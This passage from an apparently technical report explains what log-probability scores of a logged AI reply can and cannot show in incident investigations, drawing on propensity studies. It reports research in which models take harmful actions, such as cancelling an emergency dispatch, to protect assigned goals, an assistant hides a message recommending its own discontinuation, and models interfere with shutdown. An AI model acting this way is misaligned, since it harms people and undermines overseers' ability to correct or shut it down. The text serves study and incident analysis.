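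If everyone agrees that the instruction was in the prompt but not on whether it affected the reply, the ratio needs more care. The model wrote the reply with the instruction in its context, and sampled text has a higher average log-probability under the distribution it came from than under any other. Deleting almost any line will therefore tend to lower the score somewhat. *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) avoids this bias by having a model write poems and then feeding the same token IDs back in after two new prompts, one asking for a poem and one asking for a rating of the poem. Neither prompt had produced the text, so neither had an advantage. The comparison gave more than 90,000 pairs of probabilities for identical tokens. An investigator can similarly compare how much the score drops when the disputed instruction is deleted with how much it drops when a harmless line, such as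 a rule about date formats, is deleted. If deleting the harmless line lowers the score by 1 nat and deleting the instruction lowers it by 15, the wording of the reply did depend on the instruction.

Whether the harm depended on it is a separate question. By the formula at the start of this section, the 15 nats are the sum of a change in the class probability and a change in the wording:

$$15 = \log \frac{P_{\text{harm}}(c_{\text{with}})}{P_{\text{harm}}(c_{\text{without}})} + \log \frac{p(y \mid c_{\text{with}}, \text{harm})}{p(y \mid c_{\text{without}}, \text{harm})}$$

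Very different situations give the same total:

| Harmful share with the instruction | Harmful share without it | Nats from harm | Nats from wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 0 | 15 |
| 40% | 0.4% | 4.6 | 10.4 |
| 20% | 40% | −0.7 | 15.7 |

The first row could describe an instruction to answer in numbered steps and sign each reply "Your storage assistant". Without the instruction, the model gives the same bad advice in different words. In the last row, the instruction makes harm less likely, but the ratio is still 3.3 million.

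The comparison profile described earlier can hint at whether the instruction caused the harmful output, since it shows which tokens account for the 15 nats. If most of the difference is at the signature, the instruction probably affected only the style. If most of it is at a forking token, there is good reason to suspect the instruction.

The investigator can find out whether the instruction mattered by resampling both contexts, generating 1,000 replies with the instruction and 1,000 without it, and having the same judge count the harmful ones. If the counts are 412 and 398, the difference is 1.4 percentage points with a standard error of 2.2, which is no sign of an effect. Counts of 412 and 9 would show a clear effect.

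Järviniemi and colleagues recommend reporting such effects as odds ratios. A rise from 1 to 5 percent and a rise from 50 to 54 percent are both four percentage points, but the first is a much larger relative change. Here the odds of a harmful reply were 412 to 588 with the instruction and 9 to 991 without it, so the instruction multiplied the odds by about 77.

Their own study did this on a large scale. They varied 12 features of the context independently across 11 environments, collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models, and estimated each feature's effect with a logistic regression. The misbehavior was often fairly mild, such as an assistant hiding a message that recommended its own discontinuation. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between its goal and people's wishes, telling it not to do things people would disapprove of, and telling it to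 act independently or to consult people. A single instruction can therefore change how often a model misbehaves as well as how it writes, so the resampling is worthwhile.

### Comparing two versions of a model

The same reasoning applies when the investigator compares two versions of a model in the same context. An update can raise the score of the logged reply while making harmful replies less common, because training often changes a model's style, including its greetings, headings and typical length. Suppose the logged reply scores −140 under the version involved in the incident and −155 under the previous version. The update made this text 3.3 million times as likely, but the share of replies that give harmful advice could still have fallen from 6 percent to 4 percent.

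As with contexts, the comparison favors whichever version wrote the text. The investigator can reduce this bias by scoring harmful replies from both versions, or texts that neither wrote. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) used a shared set of texts to compare the average log-probability per token under three base models and two instruction-tuned variants of each. The texts came from a training set for instruction tuning, so they are better suited to studying what that training changed than to a neutral comparison.

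A lower score for the logged reply is not enough to show that a fix worked. If retraining lowers the score from −140 to −200, the reply has become about $10^{26}$ times less likely, but the model may only have learned to avoid that sentence. The fix worked if a smaller share of new replies are harmful than before, both in the original context and in similar ones.

### When a token's probability predicts an action

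In some set-ups, a single token determines what the model does next, so that token's probability is a good forecast of behavior. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) tested this on one open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*. They combined 14 goals with 18 harms to create 252 conflicts where the model can protect its assigned goal only by doing something harmful. The goals ranged from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing 100 deaths, and the harms from delaying someone's non-urgent help to cancelling an emergency dispatch and leaving a person to die.

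The experiment had two stages:

1. The model chose between harm and refusal by answering with a single letter. The researchers read the probabilities of the two letters and rescaled them to add up to 1.
2. They put one of the letters into the transcript as the model's answer, then told the model to act by calling one of two tools. One tool carried out the harm and the other declined it.

The researchers sometimes drew the letter at random from the model's own probabilities and sometimes inserted it themselves. By inserting both letters in turn, they could see what followed even a choice the model almost never made. Each conflict had ten versions of the prompt and five actions per version, for 12,600 responses in total.

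After an inserted harmful choice, the model took the harmful action 2,483 times out of 2,520, or about 98 percent. After an inserted refusal it did so 71 times out of 2,520, or about 3 percent. If $w$ is the probability of the harmful choice, and $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the probabilities of a harmful action after each choice, then

$$P(\text{harmful action}) = (1-w)\,q_0 + w\,q_1 \approx 0.034 + 0.947\,w$$

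The constants come from a regression that adjusts for the wording and order of the options, so they differ slightly from the raw shares. A conflict with $w = 0.4$ should lead to harmful action about 41 percent of the time. The observed rates were close to this line, and letting $q_0$ and $q_1$ vary from conflict to conflict hardly improved the predictions.

The result has several limits. The choice was already in the transcript when the model acted, so the experiment measured how consistently the model follows an answer it has apparently just given. The formula follows from the laws of probability, so the two rates have to match once the model nearly always sticks to its choice. The action rate was close to 0 or 1 in 197 of the 252 conflicts, which leaves only 55 to test the middle of the line. The researchers tested only one model and gave it no option other than the two tools.

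The closest equivalent in an incident log is a point where an agent names the tool it will use, though most harmful outputs contain no such point. If the agent can choose between a tool that deletes the backup and one that asks a member of staff, the probability of a tool's name, given the text before it, is nearly the probability that the agent takes that action.

### When choices and behavior diverge

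Jaipersaud and Creager also found large differences when they presented the same conflicts in other ways. They wrote 94 of them as short fictional scenarios and changed only how the model had to respond, then moved them into a simulated office mailbox:

| How the model met the conflict | Harmful share |
|---|---|
| Scenario, choice between two letters | 37.5% |
| Scenario, one sentence describing the next action | 47.8% |
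| Scenario, one tool call from a list of five | 73.8% |
| Mailbox, with the facts and the harmful option stated | 45.3% |
| Mailbox, with only the facts stated | 25.4% |
| Mailbox, where the model had to find the facts itself | 2.8% |

An investigator who relied on the forced choice would have underestimated harmful tool calls by half and overestimated harm in the last mailbox by a factor of 13. The last figure doesn't mean that the model usually refused. In 84 percent of those runs it neither did the harm nor declined it. Of the runs that did reach a decision, roughly one in six was harmful. (An author read 30 of the runs and agreed with the language-model judge on 25, so a rate as low as 2.8 percent is quite uncertain.)

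The forced choice was better at ranking the conflicts. Adding the fictional scenario shifted the model's preferences towards refusal by a roughly constant amount, and the rank correlation between preferences with and without it was 0.69. A quick forced-choice test can therefore help an investigator decide which situations to examine first.

In earlier studies of multiple-choice questions, first-token probabilities predicted written answers less well. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that they heavily misrepresented the answers instruction-tuned models wrote, especially on sensitive topics where a refusal was likely. In *Look at the Text* (2024), the first-token answer matched the written answer for only one tested model, Mistral. Those models are now old. Jaipersaud and Creager also ended each forced-choice prompt with "Final answer:", which probably helped because the next token then had to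 be the answer, not the start of an explanation.

If the first token doesn't determine what follows, its probability is weak evidence about the rest of the output. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) made models begin their answers to problems with each of their 20 most probable first tokens. In instruction-tuned models, probability dropped steeply from the most probable token to the twentieth, but the answers stayed about equally accurate. In the base version of Gemma 4 31B, however, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 70 to 55 percent.

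The evidence is mixed on whether a model's answers to one version of a prompt predict its answers to another, even for harmless questions with one-word answers. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name things such as a tree or a painter, with and without a one-word limit. Oak was the most common tree in both cases, making up 94 percent of answers with the limit and 95 percent without it. But the most common painter was Picasso with the limit and Vincent van Gogh without it. When the models were ranked by how unusual their answers were, the rankings with and without the limit had a correlation of only 0.58.

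A stated preference may also fail to carry over to a different kind of task. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries. The choices were coherent enough that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted the rest with 94 percent accuracy. The researchers then told each model that a sponsor would fund either a high-ranked or a low-ranked outcome if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Judges who didn't know the condition preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers urged the models to try hard, judges preferred that work 76.8 percent of the time, so the test could detect differences in quality.

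That is good evidence that a preference in a forced choice doesn't work as a general motive. It is weaker evidence about incidents, because writing a better essay differs from choosing a harmful action. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to the investigator's problem because it compares two kinds of choices. In its control condition, the models showed more concern for other people and the environment when researchers asked about their preferences than when the models played a game with real trade-offs. In the game, they favored their own payoff more than expected.

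### Is an output probability itself a propensity?

Researchers disagree about whether the probability of a behavior is a model's propensity or only evidence of it.

Some researchers define propensity as a probability. *PropensityBench* (2025) defines it as the likelihood that a model pursues harmful actions if it has the power to. It puts a model in simulated tasks where the model can use either a safe tool or a quicker, harmful one, and counts how often the model picks the harmful one. Jones and colleagues likewise treat the probability of a harmful reply as a continuous measure of a request's risk, even if the one reply they sampled was safe. The research lab Transluce uses a mathematical lower bound to find rare behaviors, and calls it a "propensity bound" in the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*.

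The best argument for this view is that a language model's probabilities are part of how it works. Under one philosophical theory of probability, a coin has a physical tendency to land heads, which explains why heads come up at a stable rate. People can read a language model's tendency directly before any token is drawn, whereas they can only estimate a coin's from many tosses. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), which reads choices between two moral scenarios from the probabilities of "1" and "2", points out that studies of people can only approximate such a probability by repeating the question. Defining propensity as a probability also avoids speculation about hidden traits.

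The other side regards a propensity as an underlying property that explains behavior in many situations. Järviniemi and colleagues give the example of a model that interferes with its own shutdown less often than other models. It may care less about its survival, or it may be more reluctant to interfere with any process that people have set up. Both explanations fit the same rate of interference, but they predict different behavior when a threat to the model doesn't look like a shutdown.

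Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, add that an average rate depends on which situations a benchmark happens to include, and that it can confuse an unwillingness to do something with an inability to do it. They estimate a model's position $\theta$ on a scale, such as risk aversion, from its results on many tasks. Each task has a range of positions, from $b_l$ to $b_u$, in which the model is likely to succeed:

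$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $a$ sets how sharply success falls off at the edges, and $A$ scales the peak to 1. Suppose a model that likes red has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to a mistake. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. Results on many such tasks narrow down $\theta$, but a single result fits a wide range of values.

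Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that estimates from one benchmark predicted behavior on tasks they had held back. A description of past rates wouldn't necessarily do that. But the four traits they tested, including color preference and introversion, have little to do with serious harm. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the approach to more traits. Jaipersaud and Creager's data also fit the idea of an underlying structure. In separate comparisons, the model ranked the goals by importance and the harms by severity. Those two scales explained about 56 percent of the variation in its preferences on conflicts left out of the fit.

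The better choice depends on what the investigator has to predict. To predict the chance that the incident recurs in the same context under the same settings, the investigator needs only the class probability, not a hidden trait. To predict behavior in untested contexts, the investigator also needs some account of why the model behaved as it did, because a rate from one context is only one data point. The score of one logged text isn't a propensity on either view, since both concern a kind of behavior rather than one wording of it.

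### Which claims the score supports

| Claim | Does the score support it? | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded model could have produced this text under the recorded settings | Yes, if no token has a sampling probability of zero | Replay with the original seed, or a check of average surprisal |
| The model did produce this text | No | Secure logs that the model and operator could not alter |
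| The harm was a fluke | Only if the harm has very few possible wordings | Count harmful replies among fresh samples from the original context |
| The model was likely to do harm in this context | Only if the score is high, because it is a lower bound | The same count |
| The wording depended on a particular instruction | Yes, if removing the instruction lowers the score much more than removing harmless lines does | Score the text with several control edits |
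| The harm depended on that instruction | No | Resample with and without the instruction and compare the odds of harm |
| An update made the model more harmful | No | Resample both versions in the same contexts |
| A fix worked | No | Resample the fixed model in the original context and in related ones |
| The model has a high propensity to cause this harm | No | Estimate class probabilities over a representative sample of contexts |
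| The model meant to cause harm | No | Vary the possible motives one at a time and see which of them change its behavior |
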